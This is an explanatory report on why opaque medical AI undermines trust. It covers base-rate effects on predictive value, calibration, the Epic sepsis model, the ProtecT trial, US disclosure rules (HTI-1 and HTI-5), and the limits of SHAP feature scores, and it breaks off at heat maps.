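# Why medical AI that cannot explain its recommendations undermines trust in medical decisions

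## A recommendation for surgery without a usable reason

Medical AI systems find patterns in the records of past patients and use them to produce a diagnosis, forecast or treatment recommendation for a new one. Developers have built them to read scans, predict which patients will need intensive care and help surgeons decide whether to operate. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot usefully trace how one leads to the other. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about how much that matters if the advice is usually right. The question is harder to dismiss when the advice leads to something irreversible, such as an operation.

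In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen describes a hypothetical patient with prostate cancer who has two main options. Active surveillance means regular tests, with treatment only if the tumour advances. Radical prostatectomy, the surgical removal of the prostate, can eliminate the tumour but may leave him impotent or incontinent. His physician recommends surgery and carefully explains the steps, benefits and risks. She does not mention that she reached her recommendation through an AI system, which advised surgery after analysing his age, tumour size and other details in his electronic record. Cohen asks whether she has obtained informed consent. On his reading of US law, doctors are generally not liable for failing to disclose their use of such a system.

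Suppose instead, in an invented example, that she does tell him. He asks why the system favours surgery in his case, and all she can find is that its developers trained it on 40,000 earlier patients and that it was right in 90% of test cases. These are training-data statistics, figures about the cases a model learned from or was tested on. Both may be true, but if the system advised the next patient to leave his tumour alone and he asked why, he would get the same two figures.

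### How the model arrives at its advice

Most systems of this kind learn from labelled cases, a method called supervised learning. Developers collect old cases, each with inputs and a label. The inputs are details from the patient's record, such as his age and tumour size. The label is the answer the model should learn to give. Suppose the label for the prostate system is whether the cancer spread within ten years in a man whose doctors monitored it without treating it.

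The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start with more or less arbitrary values, so the output for the first patient is useless. The training program measures how far that output is from the label and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this many times across all the cases, until the gaps stop shrinking. In symbols, if x is a patient's inputs, y is the patient's label and f(x; w) is the model's output with parameters w, training searches for the w that minimizes the sum of L(f(x; w), y) over all patients, where L measures the gap.

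No part of that sum represents a medical reason. Any parameter settings that make the gaps small are acceptable, whether they track the tumour's biology or a quirk of record-keeping that correlates with it. Developers then test the finished model on cases they held back, and the share it classifies correctly is the 90% in the patient's answer.

For a new patient, the model typically outputs just a number, such as 0.8, meant as an 80% chance that his cancer will spread if his doctors only watch it. Turning that forecast into advice to operate requires a further rule, which somebody has to write, such as recommending surgery above 0.6. The person using the system may not even see the number. Cohen describes IDx-DR, a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed onto the market in 2018. It gives a primary-care office one of two results, refer the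 patient to an eye specialist or screen again in twelve months, and no clinician has to interpret the image.

### Reasons that developers withhold and reasons that nobody has

A physician who asks a manufacturer how its system works may get no answer, either because the company prefers not to give one, perhaps to protect a trade secret, or because it cannot explain the system. W. Nicholson Price II, a legal scholar whom Cohen quotes at length, distinguishes developers who "will not" share how an algorithm works from those who "cannot". Price gives two reasons why a developer might be unable to. The model may follow explicit rules that are too complicated for anyone to understand, such as a zone of high stroke risk defined by many measurements at once. Or the system may learn in such a way that even its programmers don't know which factors went into the result. Cohen adds that this is true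 of some medical systems but certainly not all.

Secrecy and opacity need different remedies. If a secret system turns out to be a checklist of three questions, a regulator or a court can order the company to publish it, and physicians can then see how it reaches its recommendations. In the rest of this report, an opaque model is one that stays opaque even with full access. If the company published it, the physician would get a file of perhaps millions of numbers. Many commercial systems could be both secret and opaque, and forcing the company to disclose such a system would end only the secrecy.

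*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity. A model has training opacity when experts cannot explain how its training data produced its parameters. This is common, because learning algorithms are so sensitive that a small change in the data, even in the order of the cases, can lead to a different finished model. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot explain why it turns a given input into a given output. The main cause is size, since a diagnostic model has more weighted parameters than anyone can hold in mind.

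The prostate patient is asking about inference, that is, what in his record led to the advice. The figure of 40,000 patients is about how the model was trained, and it explains little even about that, since a head count does not show how those patients shaped the parameters. More statistics of the same sort would not answer his question.

### Explaining the advice and justifying it

If the model were fully interpretable, the physician could tell the man that his tumour size and age had pushed its output above the threshold for recommending surgery. That would be an explanation of why the model gave this output for him. He might still ask why a tumour of that size is a reason to operate on him. He would then be asking for a justification, an account of why acting on the output is medically reasonable in his case.

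The computer scientist William Swartout encountered this gap more than forty years ago in expert systems, which are programs with hand-written rules. His test case was an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. His paper *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reproduces what the program printed when a user asked how it handled calcium. If blood calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 and added high calcium to its reasons for reducing the dose. This is an excellent explanation because it comes straight from the code, so it always matches what the program does.

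It gives no medical reason, though. High calcium makes it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, and digitalis has the same effect, so the two together can bring on a dangerous rhythm. The programmers chose the rule for this reason, but they did not need to include the reason in the program, which ran correctly without it. Swartout compared this to baking a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Yet medical users did ask for reasons. In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program in informal sessions that he did not formally analyse, and one of them asked why they wanted a temporary reduction at all. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

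Physicians expect to be able to question a human consultant, and Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, says the consultant must be able to show that "sound medical principles and knowledge were used" in reaching the answer. He thought most physicians would not accept a program that takes in data and returns only a verdict. He therefore had a second program write the digitalis advisor from a stock of medical facts and treatment principles and record each step, so that users could ask for the reasons behind a rule.

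That remedy worked because somebody had reasons to record. The developers of a model trained on labelled cases may have had good reasons for choosing the data and the label, but no one decided how much a given tumour size should count, so there is no lost reasoning to recover. In that respect the prostate patient is worse off than the users of the old digitalis program, who had the explanation and could find the justification in a pharmacology textbook.

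A good justification also need not be the actual reason for a decision, as Hatherley and colleagues point out. In their example, a manager turns down a proposal, citing lack of money, when his real motive is fear for his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but it does not guide his decision, since he would still refuse if the money became available. The prostate physician could end up in the same position. She can probably make a respectable case for surgery from the man's scans and her own training, whatever happened inside the model. But if she is really following the software, a new scan that undercut her stated case would not change her advice, and he would have no way to tell.

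### Trust, reliance and deserving trust

None of this yet shows that a missing reason harms trust, a word with several meanings. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the clinic means letting the advice change the decision. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own judgement also affect it.

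People can therefore rely on something they do not trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, also notes. Cohen mentions that a physician might be formally free to ignore a system's recommendation while the patient's insurer pays only for the recommended treatment. Researchers could then learn very little about what doctors think of the system by counting how often they follow it.

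More trust is also not always better. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of the automation at risk. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and setting it aside when it is worse. An explanation that made the prostate physician more comfortable with the system would not help if she then followed its mistakes more readily.

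Lee and See sort the grounds her trust could rest on into performance (how well the automation does its job), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). The 90% figure is about performance, and a manufacturer's leaflet might cover purpose, but an opaque model gives her no information about process. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See suggest that trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on one ground than on several. If that also holds for medical software, a physician who had only the success rate to go on might give up on a good system after one bad result. However, Lee and See also point out that trust is most useful where a complete understanding is impractical. Few patients could follow the pharmacology of their anaesthetic, for example, but they still agree to have it.

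Some philosophers think software is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, contrasts a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a chronically ill man turning to the family doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. Both rely on someone else's behaviour, but on this view only the patient trusts, because he expects goodwill from his doctor and his trust places her under an obligation. Software has no goodwill and cannot take on obligations, so Hatherley concludes that it can be reliable but never trustworthy. *Medical AI* (2024), a reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust implies that medical AI can be trustworthy.

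The dispute is partly about what "trust" means. By Lee and See's definition, a patient can trust a program, but he may not have good grounds to. He usually depends on someone else for those grounds. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a chain in which the patient trusts the physician, who has to decide whether to trust the system. They argue that an opaque model threatens the whole chain because it deprives the physician of sufficient reason to believe the system. That step is open to dispute. The philosopher Alex John London, for example, holds that accuracy should take priority over explanation, and a tested success rate does give the physician some reason to believe the system. Whether that reason is sufficient depends on who is asking for it and for what purpose.

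### Who needs a reason, and for what

The physician needs a reason she can use to check the advice. If she had been inclined to leave the tumour alone, she and the system now disagree, and one of them is wrong about this man. She would ask a human colleague what he had seen that she had missed, or whether he knew about the latest biopsy. Without access to the reasoning behind an output, a clinician cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with it. Hatherley and colleagues call this the reconciliation problem and list it among the ethical difficulties of opaque medical AI. The physician is just as poorly placed to notice when the output rests on a bias in the data or an accidental pattern.

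The patient needs a reason to choose surgery or refuse it, and a list of the model's parameters would be useless to him. Mattioli and Pelillo say that physicians need causal detail that justifies an intervention, whereas patients need an explanation in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes they can understand. This man has to weigh the danger from the tumour against the chance of living with incontinence or impotence, and another man with an identical record might reasonably choose differently.

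A court or a hospital needs a reason only later, if something goes wrong. If the operation leaves the man incontinent and his cancer turns out to be one that would never have spread, people would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible rather than the software, as Hatherley observes of fatal misdiagnoses. To divide responsibility among them, an investigator has to find out whether the fault lay in the training cases, in the cut-off that turned a forecast into advice, or in the physician's decision to follow that advice.

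## What training-data statistics say about one patient

The prostate patient would be mistaken, though understandably, to take the system's 90% success rate as the chance that its advice is right in his case. The error could be large even if the developers measured everything honestly.

### What the 90% counts

In this example, a prostate cancer is aggressive if it would spread within ten years in a man whose doctors only watched it, and the system flags men it classes as having one. Its sensitivity is the share of men with aggressive cancer whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of men without aggressive cancer whom it doesn't flag. Both rates are measured in groups of men defined by whether they have aggressive cancer, which is what a flagged man wants to find out. The rate he needs is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged men who have aggressive cancer.

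In an invented example, developers test a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 men, half of whom have aggressive cancer. The system correctly flags 450 of the 500 men who have it and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 who do not, so 90% of its flags are right. A hospital then installs the system in a clinic where only 100 of every 1,000 men have aggressive cancer. There it correctly flags 90 of those 100 men and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so only half of its flags are right.

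| | Developers' test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Men with aggressive cancer | 500 | 100 |
| Men without it | 500 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 50 | 90 |
| Missed cancers | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly unflagged | 450 | 810 |
| Share of all men classified correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 50% |

The developers' claim of 90% accuracy still holds in the clinic, where the system classifies 900 of 1,000 men correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would do equally well there. But a man whom the system flags has a 50% chance of having aggressive cancer, and if his physician quotes the 90% figure in support of surgery, he will almost certainly misunderstand it, even though it is true.

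In general, if p is the share of patients who have the condition, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the probability that a patient it flags as ill is actually ill is 90% when half the patients tested are ill, 50% when one in ten is, and about 8% when one in a hundred is. Developers can have a good reason to test on a group in which half the patients are ill, since they would otherwise need far more patients to measure sensitivity precisely. But the resulting probability can mislead when someone applies it to a group with a different proportion of ill patients.

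The flag is still informative. A flagged man's chance of aggressive cancer rises from 10% to 50%, and an unflagged man's falls to about 1%. A 50% chance would be a good reason for another scan or a biopsy, but a much weaker reason to remove the prostate.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, draw a broader conclusion from a similar case, a pneumonia detector with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They accept that such a model can give an individual patient a probability, such as 87%, but argue that population figures can never provide the categorical certainty that a diagnosis often requires. Most medical tests have the same limit, and doctors act on them every day, so a probability can be good enough. The problem with the 90% is that it is the wrong probability for the individual patient.

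### When 80% means 80%

A physician would learn more from the score behind the flag, such as 0.8, than from the success rate, provided she can see the score and the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of patients who score 0.8 have the condition. Researchers check calibration by grouping patients with similar scores and counting how many in each group had the condition.

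To be useful, a model has to be well calibrated and also give higher scores to the patients who have the disease. If 10% of the men in a clinic have aggressive cancer, a program that gave every man a 10% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to treat.

A model that is well calibrated in one place can also be badly calibrated in another. Half the men in the developers' test had aggressive cancer, so the starting odds, before anyone looked at a man's record, were 1 to 1. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in that test, so the details in this man's record multiplied the odds by four. In the clinic the starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by four gives 4 to 9, or a risk of about 31%. This assumes that men with aggressive cancer have similar records in both places, as do men without it. With its cut-off of 0.6, the software will recommend surgery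 to this man, although his actual risk is about half the cut-off.

A hospital can correct this by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its scores to match what happens to local patients. The arithmetic is easy, but to see that the scores need correcting, someone has to know what share of the test patients had the disease.

### Which patients count as similar

Suppose the hospital has recalibrated the model, and 80 of every 100 men who score 0.8 have aggressive cancer. Half of those 100 men have a father or brother who died of the disease, and 48 of these 50 have aggressive cancer. Of the 50 with no such family history, 32 do. The patient has no such family history. His estimated risk is 80% if it is based on all 100 men, and 64% if it is based only on the 50 without that history.

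Both figures accurately describe groups he belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency of disease, and the frequencies alone do not determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn gave a medical example in *The Logic of Chance*. If nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, but nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it, should a doctor recommend Madeira to John Smith, a consumptive Englishman?

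Statistics from a narrower group fit the patient better but are less certain, because the group contains fewer people. If a model is right for 90% of 1,000 test patients, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. If it is right for 18 of the 20 who share the patient's age, tumour type and family history, the margin is about 13 points. Adding enough details leaves only the patient in the group, and nobody yet knows that patient's outcome.

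A predictive model partly automates this choice. Training determines which details make patients count as similar, and a model trained on thousands of records may well do that better than a doctor could. But if the model is opaque, the physician cannot tell which details counted. She should lower her estimate because the man has no family history if the score ignores that fact, but if the score already reflects it, she would be counting it twice. A list of the model's inputs would help if family history were not on it. If family history is listed, she would need an explanation of this particular score to know how much it counted.

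### Unfamiliar patients and new hospitals

Some patients have no close counterparts in the training data. Toma and Yusupov cite tests of fracture detectors on children's wrist X-rays. Children's bones have growth plates, areas of cartilage that adult bones lack, and models trained on patients of mixed ages sometimes raised so many false alarms on children that their specificity fell sharply. An overall success rate can hide this. If children make up 2% of the test cases, a model could be wrong about every one of them and still score 98%. Toma and Yusupov suggest running a second program to warn clinicians when a patient differs markedly from the people the model learned from. Such a warning would give the physician a reason to doubt the output for this particular patient, but it would not explain the output.

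A model can also fail on ordinary patients because they are at a hospital whose data it wasn't trained on. Hospitals use different scanners, order tests at different times and record things differently, and a model will learn to rely on any of these habits that correlates with the label in its training data. Researchers who tested pneumonia detectors at other hospital systems found evidence that the models had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of signs of the disease. According to Toma and Yusupov, a systematic review of deep learning in radiology found that most algorithms lost at least some accuracy on outside data, and many lost enough to matter clinically.

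The best-known case involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a major US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, far more than the prostate patient's 40,000. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They measured how often it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

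The Epic model was a form of regression, which is close to a weighted checklist. It was more secret than opaque, since outsiders could have inspected it if Epic had published the weights. But they would still have needed to test it on their own patients to learn how well it worked.

The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. A second Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, looked at when the original model produced its scores. Counting only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, they got 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to respond to a suspected infection, the model did no better than chance. Part of its apparent skill seems to have come from doctors' orders and treatments, which appeared in the record and raised the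 score. Even a correct warning is of little use to a doctor who already suspects an infection.

### Why a high risk is not yet a reason to operate

Suppose none of these problems applies, and the man really does have an 80% chance that his cancer will spread if his doctors only watch it. He still lacks a reason to have surgery. For that he needs to know how much surgery would change his chances, which is the difference

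P(spread if watched) − P(spread if operated on).

The model estimates only the patient's risk without surgery. If surgery would lower that risk from 80% to 78%, perhaps because the cancer has already spread, he would be accepting a serious risk of incontinence and impotence for very little benefit. Another man whose risk would fall from 30% to 5% has a much better reason to have surgery, although the software would rank him well below the first man.

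Estimating that difference requires comparing similar men who had different treatments. Comparing past patients who had surgery with those who did not can mislead, because doctors tend to operate on men who are fit enough for surgery and whose tumours look worrying. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in their treatment.

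ProtecT, a British trial, randomly assigned 1,643 men whose prostate cancer had not spread beyond the prostate to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Freddie Hamdy and colleagues published the 15-year results in 2023. Prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the men assigned to monitoring and 2.2% of those assigned to surgery, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 9.4% of the monitoring group and 4.7% of the surgery group. So for every 21 men assigned to surgery instead of monitoring, about one avoided this spread over 15 years.

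The same trial measured the side effects of surgery. Jenny Donovan and colleagues reported, also in 2023, that 24% of the surgery group were using pads for leaking urine after 12 years, compared with 11% of the monitoring group. After seven years, 18% of the surgery group and 30% of the monitoring group had erections firm enough for intercourse, though by year 12 the figures were low in every group.

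These are also population statistics, but they are relevant to the man's choice because they compare his options. He can decide whether roughly five fewer cases of spread per hundred men matter more to him than 13 more men wearing pads. His physician could use this comparison to justify surgery, or waiting, without knowing how the software works.

The reference class problem also applies to ProtecT's averages. Most of the men had cancers that looked low-risk at diagnosis, and about six in ten of the monitoring group later had surgery or radiotherapy, so the trial compared starting with surgery against starting with monitoring. A man who truly had an 80% chance of spread would be very unlike the average participant. The model could help here, because doctors often combine a patient's own risk with a trial's relative effect. Surgery roughly halved the risk of spread in the trial. If it did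 the same for everyone, it would lower an 80% risk to 40% and a 6% risk to 3%, so the man at 80% would have a far stronger case for surgery. But the halving is an average, and ProtecT had too few men at very high risk to show whether it holds for them.

### The model that rated asthma as good news

Using a forecast to decide on care can be dangerous when the forecast already includes the effects of treatment. In the 1990s, US researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, recounts that the most accurate was a neural network, a type of model that is usually opaque. Another model learned readable rules from the same records, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

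The pattern in the data was real because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made these patients' risk look low. The researchers expected the neural network to have learned the same pattern and feared it had learned others they could not see. They chose a simpler, less accurate model instead. Caruana's later work used interpretable models, in which doctors could find the asthma term and change it.

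Alex John London disagrees with the many people who tell this story as an argument against opaque models. He points out that the prediction was correct as an estimate of how likely a patient is to die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and a hospital could use it to find patients who might need more than the usual care. It was wrong as an estimate of how likely a patient would be to die without treatment. The outcomes of all patients in those records, not just those with asthma, reflected the care they had received. Even a simple model could have learned how dangerous asthma was if the records had included enough detail about treatment. London's remedy is to establish which decisions a data set can support, test the system on exactly those decisions and forbid its use for others. He also warns that a readable model can mislead people, because they tend to treat the associations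 in it as causes.

London is right about where the error lay, but his remedy depends on someone noticing that there are two questions. Testing the neural network on patients from the same hospitals who were left out of its training data would not have exposed the problem. The network would have scored well because those asthma patients had also been in intensive care. A trial that followed its advice could have revealed the danger, but only by harming patients. The researchers caught the problem earlier because one of their models had a rule they could read, and they knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd.

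The prostate system in the invented example partly avoids the pneumonia problem because it learned only from men whose doctors monitored them without treatment. But those doctors presumably chose monitoring because they thought waiting was safe. If most men with large tumours had surgery, the few who remained in the data were probably unusual in some other way, and the model's forecasts for large tumours depend on them. A description of how the developers selected the 40,000 patients might reveal this, but the number alone would not.

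### What the figures are good for

Training-data statistics are more useful for decisions about the system than for decisions about one patient. A hospital choosing between two products can compare their sensitivity and specificity, ideally on its own patients. If it knows how common the disease is in its clinic, it can work out how many alerts will be false and whether its staff can cope with them. It can repeat the measurements every year to see whether performance is slipping. A physician can use a description of the training data to decide when to disregard the system, for instance when her patient is 82 and the data included nobody over 75.

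All of this depends on developers disclosing more than the number of patients and a success rate. A US federal rule recently began requiring this disclosure, but the government has since decided to repeal the requirement.

The rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. HTI-1 revised the certification requirements for "decision support interventions", which include predictive tools such as sepsis alerts (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but providers need certified software for a Medicare program that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

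From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how developers had validated it, and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to state out-of-scope uses and give users access to a plain-language description from within the software. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that the disclosures were meant to help organizations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

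People often compare these disclosures to a product label, and the comparison is fair. The prostate physician might have learned from a good label that half the test patients had aggressive cancer, and realized that the 90% did not apply in her clinic. She could also have checked whether anyone had tested the system outside the hospitals that supplied its data. But she could not have learned from the label why the system recommended surgery for this man.

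In December 2025 the agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would remove both the source attributes and the risk-management duties. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gives several grounds, some of them political. President Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and issued a new one that called for removing rules that hindered American leadership in AI. ASTP/ONC treated the disclosure rules as aligned with the revoked order, though it acknowledged that it had first proposed them more than six months before that order was issued.

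ASTP/ONC's other reasons concern whether the label worked. Developers told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. The agency added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the rule had led anyone to drop a poor algorithm or test one locally. When it adopted HTI-1, the agency had estimated that better choices of sepsis model alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. It also agreed with developers that the rule burdened certified health record companies but not other technology firms that sold similar tools.

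The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, although extending the rule would also have answered it. There is little evidence about whether clinicians used the disclosures, which had been available for less than a year, and few hospitals would have had reason to publish records of who opened them. The claim that clinicians did not use them came from a trade association of the companies that had to produce them, in a letter of April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. Still, a doctor in the middle of a consultation probably will not read 31 entries about a data set. The people who choose and monitor a hospital's software are more likely to read them, though perhaps only a few times a year.

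The proposal as a whole drew more than 6,400 comments, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports, and the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. Hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A large teaching hospital might be able to repeat what the Michigan researchers did with the Epic model, but a small rural one probably could not.

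The agency, now called ONC again, released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 originally proposed, but it still repeals the source attributes and the risk-management duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* says the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and notes that developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until it does, a hospital that wants to know what share of the test patients had the disease may have to negotiate for that information when it buys the software.

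## How explanations are produced and where they fail

Even with a complete account of the training data, the prostate patient would not know why the system recommended surgery for him. Researchers have developed several ways to explain an opaque model's output. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate step produces the explanation after the model has given its output. The main alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation.

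An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. People easily confuse the two. If a pneumonia detector relied on a metal marker that one hospital's radiographers place beside the patient, an explanation that cited the marker would be faithful, even though a radiologist would find it absurd. Citing a shadow on the lung instead would be plausible but unfaithful. The radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

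### Feature scores

The prostate system bases its output on features, the separate items in a man's record, such as his age and his level of PSA, a blood marker that tends to rise with prostate cancer. A feature score measures how much one feature contributed to the output for one patient. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used way of calculating these scores, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the players are the features and the payout is the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

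Suppose a model predicts risk using only PSA and age. Its average output is 0.20 and its output for one man is 0.80, so the explanation must divide the difference of 0.60 between his PSA and his age. This requires estimating the output when only one of the two values is known. The model cannot run with a missing value, so the software keeps the man's PSA, substitutes the ages of many other patients in turn, and averages the results, which gives 0.50. Keeping his age and substituting other patients' PSA values gives 0.30.

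How much PSA adds depends on whether it comes before or after age. If it comes first, it raises the output by 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50. If it comes second, it raises the output by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. PSA's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.40. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the total rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

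With more features, the method averages over every possible order. If there are n features and v(S) is the average output when only the features in the set S are available, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee's mathematical result is that, within a broad class of scores, only this one has three attractive properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

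A division can be fair in this sense and still leave out what a physician wants to know. The second model in this table is also invented.

| Details available | First model's output | Second model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PSA only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Age only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Score for PSA** | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| **Score for age** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

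In the first model, PSA and age together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits the extra risk equally between them. In the second, PSA always adds 0.40 and age always adds 0.20. The physician sees the same scores for both models. But if the laboratory withdrew the PSA result as a mistake, the first model's estimate would drop to 0.30 and the second's to 0.40.

Scores can also mislead about whether a feature mattered. Suppose a program flags for surgery any man who has a high PSA or is over 70, and that half of all men meet each condition, independently of the other, so it flags three men in four. It will flag a man of 60 with a high PSA because of his PSA alone, and his age is irrelevant. Yet his scores are +0.375 for PSA and −0.125 for age. Age gets a negative score because being under 70 would have made a flag less likely if his PSA had been unavailable.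 The arithmetic is right, but he would probably conclude that his age had counted against surgery when it had made no difference.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that even exact scores can assign importance to irrelevant features in this way, and can also give zero to features that matter. A zero beside family history, for example, would not prove to the prostate patient's physician that the model had not used it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also finds mathematical problems with these scores, and adds that the remedies introduce further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

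In practice the scores are seldom exact. Exact scores for a model with 30 features would require trying more than a billion sets of features, so software approximates them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the standard approximations assume the features are independent of one another, which is rarely true in medicine. Filling in one patient's details from another's can create unrealistic patients, such as a man of 45 who has smoked for 40 years, and the model's outputs for them then affect real patients' scores. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that behaves well on unrealistic patients and badly on real ones. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts that SHAP is open to such attacks and repeats the advice to keep unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

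Even a perfectly calculated score would describe only how the model behaves, not what causes the disease. PSA gets 0.40 because the model's output rises with PSA, but PSA does not cause prostate cancer. Finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, typically halves a man's PSA. If this man took it, the model's output would fall, but his tumour would still be there. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) concludes that in general a feature's Shapley value has no relationship to whether that feature causes the outcome. A doctor who saw a faithful score for asthma in the pneumonia model could have caught the error, but could also have believed that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

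The best argument for feature scores is that they may help clinicians catch errors. Cinà and colleagues point out that items in a health record mean something on their own. If a program gives high scores to a patient's weight and blood sugar, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the output.

### Heat maps

A scan reaches the model as a grid of pixel brightness values. A heat map colours the scan to show which pixels affected the output. To make the usual kind, a saliency map, the software calculates for each pixel how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter or darker. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes saliency as the most common form of explanation in medical imaging.

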